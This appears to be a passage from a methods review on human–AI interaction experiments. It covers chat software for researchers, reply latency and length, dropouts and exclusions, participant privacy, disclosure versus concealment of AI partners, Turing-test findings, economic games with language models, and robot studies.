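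The server sends the whole conversation each time because many providers' models store nothing between requests. Banks and colleagues use this in DiSCoKit, where each new survey page can load a different system prompt while the conversation continues. They built the software for an experiment in which people had five minutes to write an eight-line rhyming poem with an AI that was set up to make a mistake by inserting Japanese script into one pair of lines. When the time ran out, the survey moved to a new page and loaded a prompt with instructions to refuse further help with the poem. Participants could still chat and copy out their last version, but everyone had worked on it for the same amount of time.

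Researchers can also tailor the model's prompt to each participant. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues show how to rebuild Costello's conspiracy experiment this way with Simple Chat. The survey inserts the participant's theory and her reasons for believing it into the prompt, then sends the prompt to the server, which applies it when the chat opens.

### What the tools let researchers control

Several research groups have released software that handles most of these tasks. *Generative AI as a Research Confederate* (Garvey and Blanchard, 2025) presents LUCID, and *Participant Interactions with Artificial Intelligence* (Behrend and Landers, 2025) presents QUAIL. *How to Capture and Study Conversations Between Research Participants and ChatGPT* (Kim, 2025) describes GPT for Researchers (G4R), a website where researchers set up a chat by filling in a form. Becker and colleagues ran their experiments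 with AI leaders, subordinates and teachers on their own tool, ResearchChatAI.

| Tool | What researchers can control | Other useful features |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Chat | Model, prompt, who speaks first, limits on turns and length | Works in any survey that can display a frame, and with many providers |
| LUCID | Chatbot behaviour, including manipulations that continue during the chat | Randomizes conditions and saves full transcripts |
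| QUAIL | ChatGPT content within a Qualtrics survey | Covers materials adapted to each participant as well as conversations |
| DiSCoKit | Prompt, which can change with each survey page | One chat can continue between several sets of questions |
| HARP | Prompt, model settings, tone, reply length | Records writing time, pauses and deletions; opens questionnaires at chosen moments |
| G4R | Prompt, first message, temperature, names on screen, maximum number of messages | Adds chosen text before or after every message a participant sends |
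| ResearchChatAI | Model, prompt, labels, typing delay, timer | Can block copying and pasting; exports the complete set-up |

The choice of tool should depend on the manipulation. An experiment in which a friendly chatbot turns hostile halfway through needs a tool like DiSCoKit or LUCID. With DiSCoKit, the change happens when a new survey page appears, so the comparison group should get a new page at the same point. Researchers could use G4R's added text to repeat a role reminder, like the kind that slowed persona drift in Leins and colleagues' experiment. A study that compares different companies' models needs Simple Chat or ResearchChatAI, because G4R works only with OpenAI's models.

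HARP's typing records could show that someone wrote three angry sentences and deleted two before sending the third. But people differ greatly in how they type, and Zhu and colleagues warn that these measures alone may be unreliable signs of effort. Comparing a participant's typing with her own earlier in the session would remove some of these differences. Nobody has yet run the same study with several tools to see whether people behave differently in them, so if a replication using new software fails, the change of chat window might be part of the reason.

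### Waiting time is part of the treatment

Chat services usually stream replies, showing the text as the model produces it. Without streaming, the participant waits for the complete reply. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues measured both in Simple Chat, using GPT-5.1 through two providers and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through a third, with up to 20 chats at once.

| Time until the first text appeared | With streaming | Without streaming |
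|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.55 to 2.04 seconds | 1.29 to 3.09 seconds |
| Slowest 5 percent of replies took at least | 0.67 to 20.30 seconds | 3.52 to 16.95 seconds |

In the slowest set-up, one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to begin, even with streaming. The delay depended mainly on the model and provider, and hardly at all on the number of simultaneous chats, so two conditions that use different models will usually differ in speed. The median time for a complete reply to appear ranged from 12.5 to 16.1 seconds across the set-ups, mostly because Simple Chat deliberately reveals replies at 50 characters a second, a pace researchers can change.

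Such differences can affect what participants think of the replies. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply from GPT-4o. They analysed data from 240 people, who each completed three writing or advice tasks. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The delay made no detectable difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text.

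The way text appears can matter even more. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When someone repeated an earlier question, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer to save money, choosing at random when to do so. A fresh answer took a median of 4.3 seconds to appear in full, and a replay took 0.3. Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. In a further comparison, the same 265 texts won 57 percent of their decisive votes when visitors watched them appear and 29 percent when they appeared at once. Voters called the instant versions less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

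The penalty for instant answers would probably be smaller in an ordinary experiment, where participants see one chatbot at a time. Visitors to the French site often saw an instant answer next to one that was still appearing. When both answers were instant, they also got fewer thumbs-up, but the drop was about half as large (1.4 points instead of 3.0). In addition, ten questions accounted for 62 percent of the answers the site could have replayed, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France.

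Still, many experiments mix stored and live text. If a researcher writes the chatbot's opening message in advance and the software shows it instantly, participants may judge it differently from the streamed replies that follow. Showing stored text at the same pace as live text avoids this. The researcher should also measure the pace on a participant's screen, because the French site's programmers meant replays to look streamed, but a software fault shortened the pauses.

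An earlier study, *Faster is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018), delayed a chatbot's replies according to the complexity of each reply and of the message before it. The delays made the chatbot seem more human and left people more satisfied. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), by the same team, later found that the effect of a delay depended on whether people had used a chatbot before. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and far fewer participants today would be new to chatbots, so the 2018 result may no longer hold.

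### Longer replies mean longer waits

A prompt that changes the length of replies also changes their timing. For a streamed reply,

total time = wait for the first word + length ÷ speed.

Tan and colleagues fixed the streaming speed at 25 tokens per second. At that speed, with a 2-second wait for the first word, a 100-token reply takes 6 seconds and a 400-token reply takes 18. If a warm chatbot writes the long replies and a neutral one writes the short ones, five replies take 90 seconds in the warm group and 30 seconds in the neutral group. In a five-minute session, this leaves the warm group less time to write. Without streaming, the warm group spends the extra time waiting in front of an empty screen.

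By the same formula, researchers cannot remove the difference by adjusting the timing alone, because replies that differ in length must also differ in the initial wait, the speed or the total time. The simplest remedy is to ask for replies of similar length in every condition. If length is part of what they want to study, researchers can instead randomly assign an extra delay within each condition and see how much it changes the outcome. Software can hold back a fast reply, as Tan and colleagues' did, but it cannot speed up a slow one. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots to deploy should leave the timing as it is, because its customers would experience the same waits.

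Waiting can also make people talk less. On the French site, 22 percent of visitors normally asked a second question. Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the time taken by the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to do so. These waits varied because of congestion rather than by random assignment, but a similar pattern appeared in more than four million ChatGPT replies from another service. Tan and colleagues' participants probably kept going because they had paid tasks to finish, while visitors to the website could leave. A paid experiment may therefore not show that people stop using a slow chatbot.

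### Getting participants to talk

Paid participants often want to finish quickly, and those in Becker and colleagues' experiments sent only 2.6 to 5.4 messages on average. A short chat may be enough to show that a chatbot is rude, but it gives the chatbot little time to build trust or change its approach. In the experiment with AI leaders, Becker and colleagues recommended sending at least five messages, but this was evidently not enough, since participants sent 3.3 on average.

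The software can instead keep the "next" button hidden until the participant has sent a set number of messages. This guarantees a minimum exposure, but some people will type "ok" until the button appears, and the chatbot will answer each "ok" like any other message. A minimum also hides whether people wanted to continue. Becker and colleagues found that students sent more messages to an AI teacher that kept their chats confidential, and a minimum of five messages would probably have hidden this difference. A required number of turns makes most sense when the research question is about an exchange of a particular length, such as the three rounds in the conspiracy experiment.

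A timer makes sessions easier to schedule and pay for. But slow typists and people with slow connections get fewer turns, and a visible countdown adds pressure that most everyday chats lack. Several participants in Becker and colleagues' study said they had wanted a deeper exchange but felt rushed. Researchers can run a pilot to find out how long people need, then set a limit that few of them reach.

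Paying participants a bonus for each message encourages them to send unnecessary messages. Paying for good work, as Becker and colleagues did with bonuses of up to $10.50, gives participants a reason to seek useful advice, as an employee might have. It may also make them more willing to tolerate an unpleasant chatbot than they would be at home. Researchers can also make the task impossible without the AI, but Becker and colleagues warn that this can make participants behave as they think the researcher wants.

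For most studies, an interesting task with a bonus for good work and a generous time limit disturbs the conversation least. If the number of messages is an outcome, or if researchers are studying the effect of merely having access to a chatbot, they should let people stop when they like. They then have to include people who hardly used the chatbot in the analysis, even though this makes the average effect smaller.

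### Overloaded services, pasted text and shared links

Providers limit how much an account can send. Becker and colleagues report that a new OpenAI account could initially send GPT-5 up to 500 requests and 500,000 tokens per minute. If each request contains 4,000 tokens of prompt and conversation history, the token limit allows only 125 requests per minute. With each participant sending one message a minute, a 126th simultaneous participant would cause delays or errors. Recruiting in small batches avoids this. It also suits DiSCoKit's standard database, which handles staggered arrivals better than hundreds of people at once. If a request fails, the chat should show an error message and offer to try again, and the participant should still be able to reach the final questions.

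Whether to allow copying and pasting is harder to judge. Tan and colleagues stopped participants from copying the task description so that they could not hand the whole task to the AI. Participants could still copy the AI's replies. About 90 percent copied something, and 46 percent pasted something. People who write with AI at work often copy and paste, so blocking it would make a writing study less natural. Blocking is more reasonable when the researcher wants to know what participants themselves think or remember.

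Participants may also open another AI in a second window or on their phone. If the comparison group does this, the study compares one AI with another and will probably underestimate the effect of having one. Becker and colleagues banned outside sources in their classroom experiment, where a teacher was present, but nobody can supervise an online sample this way. Typing records might help, since a long message that appears within a second was probably pasted in, but they would not show whether someone had retyped another chatbot's answer. Researchers can also ask at the end whether participants used other tools, and promise that the answer will not affect their pay.

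Anyone who has the chat page's address can open the chat outside the survey. Strangers' conversations may end up in the data, and the researcher pays for them. Simple Chat can restrict access to a list of known IDs and limit the number of conversations, turns and tokens. Someone who knows a valid ID can still get in, but the project's token limit caps the cost. These protections are off by default, so the researcher has to turn them on before recruiting anyone.

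### Dropouts and exclusions

Dropouts matter most when the conditions differ in who leaves. Suppose 200 people talk to a fast chatbot and 200 to a slow one. Half of each group is patient and would rate either chatbot 70 out of 100, while the impatient half would rate either 50. Everyone stays with the fast chatbot, so its average rating is 60. With the slow one, 50 of the 100 impatient people leave, and the average among those who remain is (100 × 70 + 50 × 50) / 150, or 63.3. The slow chatbot therefore seems 3.3 points better.

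The researcher cannot know what the missing people would have said, but she can calculate how much their absence might matter. Since 75 percent of the slow group remained, she can remove 25 percent of the fast group, once by dropping the highest ratings and once by dropping the lowest. The fast group's average is 56.7 in the first case and 63.3 in the second, so the slow chatbot's advantage is between 0 and 6.7 points for people who would stay with either one. These limits are called Lee bounds, which rely on the assumption that slowness drives some people away but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. Chen and colleagues calculated such bounds because most visitors to the French site did not vote, and instant answers still did clearly worse.

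Excluding bad conversations after assignment can cause the same error as dropouts. Tan and colleagues started with 343 people who had finished the survey, but 34 of them had no valid log because of a fault while the page was loading. Leaving these people out should not bias the comparison, since the fault happened before any contact with the model and was unrelated to the condition. Six more people withdrew their consent, failed an attention check or answered too fast.

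The other 63 exclusions are more of a concern. Tan and colleagues removed everyone whose median wait was more than 20 percent above the assigned wait, so the limits were 2.4, 10.8 and 24 seconds. A person whose connection added one second to every reply would exceed the limit in the 2-second condition but not in the other two. The rule could therefore remove more people with poor connections from the 2-second group, and these people may also judge chatbots differently. This may not have affected the results, but the similar sizes of the final groups (79, 80 and 81 people) don't show that the groups contained similar kinds of people.

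As with role failures, the safer main analysis includes everyone who answered the final questions, however the chat went. Researchers can then repeat the analysis without the failed conversations and report both results. Becker and colleagues reported results with and without 12 people who had failed attention checks in the charismatic leader experiment. Including them reduced the effect on motivation from 0.30 to 0.24 standard deviations, but every significant result stayed significant. Researchers can avoid some decisions about whom to exclude by checking attention and the connection before they assign conditions.

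### Harmful replies and private messages

Simple Chat has no content filter and relies on the model provider's safeguards. A system prompt that tells a model to be cold or manipulative may work against those safeguards. Becker and colleagues consider conversations about mental health, personal conflicts and money the most dangerous, and recommend restricting what the model can say and correcting any bad advice in the debriefing. In a study of distressed people, the debriefing may come too late, so someone with clinical training should be able to read the chats as they happen and step in.

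Participants may also reveal more to a chatbot than in a questionnaire. Simple Chat stores every message exactly as typed and sends it to the provider. It does not delete conversations automatically, so researchers who want to erase one must do so directly in the database. Its server logs also contain message text. A random ID gives little protection if participants type their name and employer into the chat.

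The consent form should therefore say where messages go and ask people not to identify themselves or others. Researchers also need an agreement with the provider about how long it keeps the data and whether it may train models on them. For sensitive subjects, Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recommend running a downloadable model on the institution's own computers, so that no outside company receives the messages.

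### What to monitor and when to stop

In DiSCoKit's poem experiment, the AI failed to make its deliberate mistakes in one of 15 trial sessions and then in 16 of 218 real ones, about 7 percent each time. The match was partly luck, since one failure in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 32 percent. It therefore makes sense to recruit a small first batch of participants, read all of their transcripts and then continue with regular checks.

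| What to monitor in each condition | What may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and very slow replies | Provider limit, outage or overloaded server | Admit nobody new until replies are normal, then use smaller batches |
| People who leave during the chat | One condition is slower, duller or more unpleasant | Pause if the gap exceeds a limit set in advance; invite those who left to answer the final questions |
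| Role failures in a sample of transcripts | Weak prompt or a changed model | Pause and repeat the pilot tests |
| Unknown IDs or a sudden rise in cost | Someone has shared the link | Close the chat and restrict access |
| Dangerous advice or signs of distress | Failed safeguards or a participant in need of help | Stop that chat at once, offer help and pause the study |

The researcher should write down these rules before the first session and apply them without looking at the main outcome. Otherwise she may be tempted to stop when the results look good. A pause should apply to all conditions, even if only one has a problem, because conditions run on different days may differ in who is online and how busy the provider is. If she changes the prompt or the model, the sessions before and after the change are two phases of the study. She can compare the conditions within each phase and report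 both results. A disappointing effect is not enough reason to drop the first phase on the grounds that its chatbot performed badly.

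## What participants are told and what they believe about the counterpart

Before a chat or game starts, participants usually read a description of their counterpart. Researchers can vary this description separately from the counterpart, for example by describing a language model as "another participant" or a person as "an AI". If an experiment has a human condition and an AI condition, its results depend on whether the counterpart, the description or both differ between them.

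### Four combinations of counterpart and label

The table shows the four combinations. The numbers are invented and stand for participants' average trust in the counterpart, out of 100.

| Actual counterpart | Participants told "human" | Participants told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 (ordinary conversation between people) | 60 (hidden human operator) |
| AI | 64 (concealed AI) | 50 (disclosed AI) |

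The two cells in a row have the same counterpart, so comparing them isolates the effect of the label. Labelling the AI as an AI instead of a human lowers trust by 14 points. Comparing the two cells in a column isolates the effect of the counterpart's behaviour. When all participants believe they are talking to a human, replacing the human with an AI lowers trust by 6 points.

Many studies compare only the two truthful cells, 70 and 50. The 20-point difference combines the effects of the counterpart and the label, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Changing the counterpart first attributes 6 points to the counterpart and 14 to the label, while changing the label first attributes 10 to each. The results differ because the label matters more for some behaviour. For example, the review *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* notes that people may find a chatbot's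 expressions of empathy inauthentic. A sympathetic sentence could therefore build trust when it is labelled as coming from a human but not when it is labelled as coming from a chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues' labelling experiment used fixed text, so participants read the same words under either label. In a live chat, researchers can keep the conversational policy the same under both labels, but not the replies. Someone who thinks she is talking to a machine may write shorter and blunter messages, and the model will then reply differently. Comparing the two labels for the same counterpart is still valid, but the result includes all the label's effects, including those that come from changes in the conversation.

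### The arguments for and against disclosure

Two of the four cells require the researcher to deceive participants. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues argue that a consent form should state clearly that participants will interact with a language model, not a human, because people need this information to decide whether to take part. Researchers who conceal a model need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

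Experimental economics also has a strong norm against deception, and many of its laboratories and journals do not accept studies that use it. Economic experiments depend on participants believing the stated rules and payments. A participant who discovers that she was deceived in one study may distrust the instructions in the next, which harms other researchers too. Psychologists more often accept deception if the study needs it and the researcher explains it afterwards. Economists usually consider omitting information less serious than lying, so they may be able to tell participants that a partner could be a person or an AI without saying which.

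The main argument against disclosure is that it can change what the experiment measures. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues cite a warning in *Can Generative AI improve social science?* (Bail, 2024) that participants who know they are dealing with an AI may respond based on their attitudes about AI rather than the interaction itself. This is a serious problem when the model stands in for a person. For example, in a study of how people respond to a rude stranger, participants who know the stranger is a chatbot may not feel insulted.

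The warning matters much less when the research question is about AI. Customers usually know when they are talking to a company's chatbot, and their attitudes toward chatbots affect how they respond to it. Concealing the AI would remove this effect, which the researcher needs to measure.

Even when participants are told they are talking to an AI, what they believe about it also depends on their opinions of particular AI systems. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on conversations with a live GPT-4.1 and finds that the model persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. Researchers should therefore record whether they disclosed the AI and exactly how they described it, including any brand name.

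### Whether people can tell

A false label is useful only if participants believe it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Turing tests, in which people try to work out whether they are talking to a human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked to a single partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real humans only 67 percent of the time.

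The same researchers then ran a harder version, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time and had to choose the human, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges, 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received background information and an instruction to convince the judge they were human. A further study with 205 people used 15-minute games.

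| How often judges chose the AI as the human | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | – | 23% | 17% |

The low figures for ELIZA show that judges were not just guessing. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they chose the real people it competed with. Jones and Bergen suggest that it matched judges' expectations of a human better than many humans did. Judges who often used chatbots or knew more about language models were no more accurate than others, so recruiting inexperienced participants is unlikely to make concealment easier.

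In the four-cell design, a model that has to pass as human needs a persona, that is, instructions to behave like a particular kind of person. A fair test of the label requires the same persona when the model appears as an AI, so participants would meet a declared AI that chats about its lectures and its weekend. If the researcher removes the persona from that condition to make it more natural, the two conditions differ in both persona and label.

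A newer test found that concealment can also work outside English and without a persona written by researchers. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) had 36 people in Finland question a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The model wrote its own role instructions after reading a description of the experiment. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 47 percent chose correctly, 44 percent chose wrongly and the rest were undecided. With so few judges, the true success rate could be about two in three.

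The Finnish judges often relied on misleading clues. When they based a judgment on language, such as slang or a missing comma, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. They did better when they looked for known limits and habits of language models. The set-up also removed some useful clues by showing both answers at the same moment and requiring the model to use roughly as many words as the human did.

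Other recent studies show that concealment can fail. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which mixed several people and AIs, human judges were right 72 percent of the time. The other published rates suggest that AIs were in the majority, and that a judge who called everyone an AI would have been right about as often. Judges still seem to have noticed differences, since they took about 66 percent of the humans for human but only about 25 percent of the AIs. The AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', and the AIs' short messages were harder to distinguish.

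Voices may be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73 percent of the time overall, and 84 percent for dialogues between a human and a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read real and generated group discussions without taking part in them, and picked the real one 61 percent of the time.

### Measuring suspicion in an ordinary experiment

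A researcher can't use these figures to predict how many of her own participants will see through a false label. Judges in a Turing test know that a machine may be present and try to detect it, while participants who are told they will chat with another participant have less reason to look for one. But if the model in an experiment has to give advice or argue a case, its long, well-organized replies may reveal that it is a machine.

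What participants believe about the counterpart can also depend on the behaviour being studied. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play two repeated games with people. In one version, they asked the model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. This led to more successful coordination and cooperation, and participants more often believed they were playing with a human. A researcher could not tell from the improved cooperation alone whether it came from the model's better choices or from participants' belief that they were playing with a person.

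It therefore makes sense to ask participants at the end, after the main outcomes have been measured, who or what they thought they were dealing with and how sure they were. Asking earlier may itself make them suspicious. Researchers should also ask participants who had a real human partner, since the 2024 Turing test suggests that some people will doubt even a true label. Excluding participants who doubted what they were told would be the same error as excluding those who fail a manipulation check.

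### What people expect of an AI opponent

Economic games with real payments show more precisely how people treat an AI, because researchers can compare a few well-defined choices. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used the beauty contest game, in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100 and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If all players expect each other to reason perfectly, they all choose 0. Human players usually choose much higher numbers, so the best choice depends on what a player expects of the others.

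The 72 participants were university students. They first played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The instructions named both models and their developers. The winner received £3, split in a tie. On average, students chose 29 against humans and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to that answer. Four expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

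These expectations were wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 for their numbers two months earlier, and both had chosen 50. If a student chose *x*, the target was

(2/3) × (50 + 50 + *x*) / 3.

For *x* = 0 the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. By the same calculation, any number below 50 would have won the whole prize. The students had not seen the models' choices, so the experiment measured only their expectations, not how they would have responded after seeing the models play.

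The order of the tasks is a weakness, because students always played against humans first and may simply have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions before the relevant game against humans. In those three sessions, the average difference was 4.1 points, compared with 6 in the full sample, and was no longer significant. The increase in zeros was about as large as in the full sample but fell just short of significance.

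### Playing ten rounds with GPT-4

In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) tested alter_ego, a software package they had written to connect language models to oTree. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a live model. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. The table shows what each player earned per round, in cents.

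| | Participant cooperates | Participant defects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 cooperates | 20 each | Participant 28, GPT-4 0 |
| GPT-4 defects | Participant 0, GPT-4 28 | 8 each |

In August 2023, 304 people recruited through a laboratory in Cologne played ten rounds of a game with GPT-4. GPT-4 moved first in each round, and the participant saw its choice before responding. Participants were told that the other player was an artificial intelligence, and GPT-4 was told in its prompt that its partner was human. Depending on the condition, the instructions described the game in neutral terms, as defence against a joint enemy, or as competition in a market.

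In the first round, 41 percent of participants defected under the neutral description, 32 percent under the joint-enemy description and 44 percent under the market description. GPT-4 usually began by cooperating but retaliated strongly against people who defected. Under the neutral description, participants who defected in the first round earned 102 cents over the whole game, while those who cooperated earned 169. Participants chose their own first moves, so some of this gap may reflect other differences in how they played. Still, many participants seem not to have expected the model to punish them.

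Engel and colleagues also had GPT-4 play against itself. With the neutral description, it cooperated 99.5 percent of the time, much more than in the games with people. But the two kinds of game differed both in how the partner behaved and in how GPT-4's prompt described the partner. No participants played each other, and none played GPT-4 without knowing it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of their behaviour was due to being told that their partner was an AI.

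### Who gets the money an AI earns

Engel and colleagues paid the participants but not GPT-4, although the instructions said that both players would earn money. This matters because many people care about what their partner receives. In this game, whatever GPT-4 does, a participant who cooperates gives up 8 cents and adds 20 to the other player's earnings. Suppose she values each cent that goes to another person at *w* times a cent of her own. If the game had only one round, she would cooperate when

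20*w* > 8, or *w* > 0.4.

Someone who values another person's money half as much as her own would thus cooperate with a human. If she realizes that nobody receives the AI's 20 cents, she has no such reason to cooperate, even if she has nothing against AI. The experimenter keeps the money, as in the games with computer players that March reviewed. Participants could therefore cooperate less with AI simply because no one receives its earnings. Repeated games reduce this problem but don't remove it. Giving up 8 cents now may lead the model to cooperate in the next round, so even a selfish participant has a reason to cooperate until near the end.

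The task instructions that Barak and Costa-Gomes published do not specify who would receive a prize won by a model in the beauty contest. A student who wants only to win can ignore this, but the four students who expected the models to cooperate apparently thought the models had an interest in sharing.

Telling a model that it will earn money, or instructing it to maximize its earnings, may change how it plays but does not mean that anyone receives the money. In a 2022 experiment, Johnson and Obradovich paid OpenAI according to its model's behaviour. Engel and colleagues, who mention this experiment, doubt that such payments affect a model as money affects people. They suggest testing whether models act differently when a person, a charity, a political party or their own developer benefits. The recipient probably matters to participants, since someone might happily give money to a charity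 through an AI but not to a large technology company.

### An AI that plays for a real person

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) used a more convincing solution in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In their online experiment with 2,905 people, ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of another participant, who received the resulting money, so the money went to the same person whether that person or ChatGPT decided.

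The pairs played a prisoner's dilemma and four other games. In the trust game, one player can entrust money to the other, who decides how much to return. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both cooperate, and in the coordination game, they earn more by choosing the same option. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Each pair received payment for one randomly chosen interaction.

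In some conditions, participants made two decisions in advance, one in case their partner decided personally and one in case ChatGPT decided. They knew that only the decision matching what happened would count. They had not seen ChatGPT play, so the difference between their two decisions shows the effect of the label and the expectations that go with it.

| Participant's decision | If the person decides | If ChatGPT decides |
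|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Makes the most common choice in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

A person received the money in both cases, so the lack of a human recipient cannot explain these differences. Participants expected ChatGPT to be less trustworthy and cooperative than a person. They also reported caring less about equality when ChatGPT made the decision.

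In some conditions ChatGPT took over from the partner at random, while in others the partner chose whether to delegate. Random takeover gives the cleaner estimate of the label's effect, because participants may infer something about a partner from the choice to delegate. On an index of how much participants' decisions contributed to the players' payoffs, the gap between human and AI was 0.04 with random takeover (0.69 against 0.65) and 0.08 with voluntary delegation (0.71 against 0.63). However, Dvorak and colleagues found no significant difference in prosocial behaviour towards the AI between the two situations.

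Another group knew that their partner might have delegated but could not see whether this had happened, so they made only one decision per game. Partners delegated 41 percent of the time. If participants had weighted their responses to humans and AI by that rate, the index would have been about 0.67 or 0.68. The actual index was 0.71, no lower than with a partner known to be human.

People may treat a partner as human when they are unsure, until they learn otherwise. The format may also have exaggerated the reaction to a known AI. Asking the same person for one decision about a human and another about an AI draws attention to the difference and may suggest that she should treat them differently. Giving each group of participants only one label would show how much the format affects their decisions.

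Dvorak and colleagues offered another 647 people a bonus for identifying which decisions ChatGPT had made. The participants could do so only when they also saw written reasons for the decisions. People are therefore much less likely to detect a concealed AI in a game where they only press a few buttons than in one where the players can talk.

### Real AI, or only the word "AI"

Reports on "human–AI interaction" studies do not always make clear whether any AI took part. The table compares the three game experiments with Naito and Shirado's experiment on prediction, described earlier.

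| Study | Source of the AI's decisions | What participants were told | Who received the AI's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues | Live GPT-4 | The partner is an AI | Nobody |
| Barak and Costa-Gomes | One answer from each model, collected beforehand | The opponents are ChatGPT and Claude | Not specified in the published instructions |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT | A person or ChatGPT decides, or it could be either | A real participant |
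| Naito and Shirado | No AI made predictions | An AI system makes the prediction | The AI earned nothing |

A study can measure what participants expect of an AI without using a real one. If participants decide once and see no response, a real AI could not have influenced their choice. Using one makes the instructions true, and for that researchers only need to collect its answers beforehand. But Engel and colleagues needed a working model to discover that it would retaliate and that many participants had not prepared for this.

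In simple games, researchers can isolate the effect of the label without lying. People and models often make the same move, such as cooperating in the first round, so a researcher could collect real moves from both, keep only the identical ones, and tell each participant truthfully whether a person or a model made the move she faces. Paying the partner's earnings to a person in both cases would keep the financial consequences the same. This doesn't work for open conversation, because a person and a model will almost never write the same messages. Researchers must then either get approval for deception or tell participants that their partner could be a person or an AI and measure what they come to believe.

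## Running experiments with robots

A robot that converses using a language model has to do more than a chatbot to answer. It has to detect that the person has finished speaking, turn the speech into text, send the text to the model, turn the reply into speech, and move its face or arms to match. If the software misrecognizes the speech, the model answers the wrong words, and the error affects everything that follows. If the software mishears some accents more often than others, people in the same condition will have different conversations for reasons unrelated to their opinions or character. Researchers therefore need to keep the sound recording as well as the recognized text.

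Robots can also break down, run out of power and hurt people. In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), a robot offered cookies to passing students. The researchers kept spare robots ready and left the robot plugged in because its battery would not have lasted. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots with language models and names physical danger as one reason some teams keep a person in partial control.

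Samples tend to be small because a laboratory usually has few robots and tests one participant at a time. The 84 studies covered by *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robert, Alahmad and colleagues, 2020) had a median of 36 participants. A study that splits 36 people evenly between two robots needs an effect of almost one standard deviation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The effects of a chatbot's small talk, described earlier, were between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. Letting every participant meet both robots makes smaller effects detectable, but meeting the first robot may change how people react to the second.

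Most participants also meet the robot only once. Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, in *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, examined 96 studies presented at the main conference on human–robot interaction (HRI) from 2013 to 2015. Only 5 had more than one session, so the rest could not show how people treat a robot once it is no longer new to them.

### Who or what controls the robot

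The simplest robots used in experiments have fixed behaviour, making the same movements and saying the same sentences whatever the participant does. In a fully autonomous robot, software selects the robot's responses without human help, while in a Wizard of Oz set-up a hidden operator selects them. Researchers can also combine these methods, for example by letting software direct the robot's gaze while a person selects its sentences.

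Baxter and colleagues distinguish two jobs an operator can do. In a perceptual set-up, the operator replaces a function that software could already perform, such as recognizing speech. In a cognitive set-up, the operator decides what the robot says or does, so participants may credit the robot with abilities that no robot has.

Several reviews have counted how often researchers use each method. The table includes *A Systematic Literature Review of Experiments in Socially Assistive Robotics* (Erich, Hirokawa and Suzuki, 2017), which covers humanoid robots that help people such as patients or children with autism.

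| Review | Studies covered | Hidden or manual operator | Autonomous | Mixed | Fixed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter and colleagues | 96 from one conference, 2013–2015 | 25 | 46 | – | – |
| Erich and colleagues | 16 on humanoid assistive robots, up to early 2016 | 7 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Robert and colleagues | 84 on personality, up to 2017 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 86 on robots with language models, 2021–2025 | 8 (also counted in other columns) | 46 | 37 | – |

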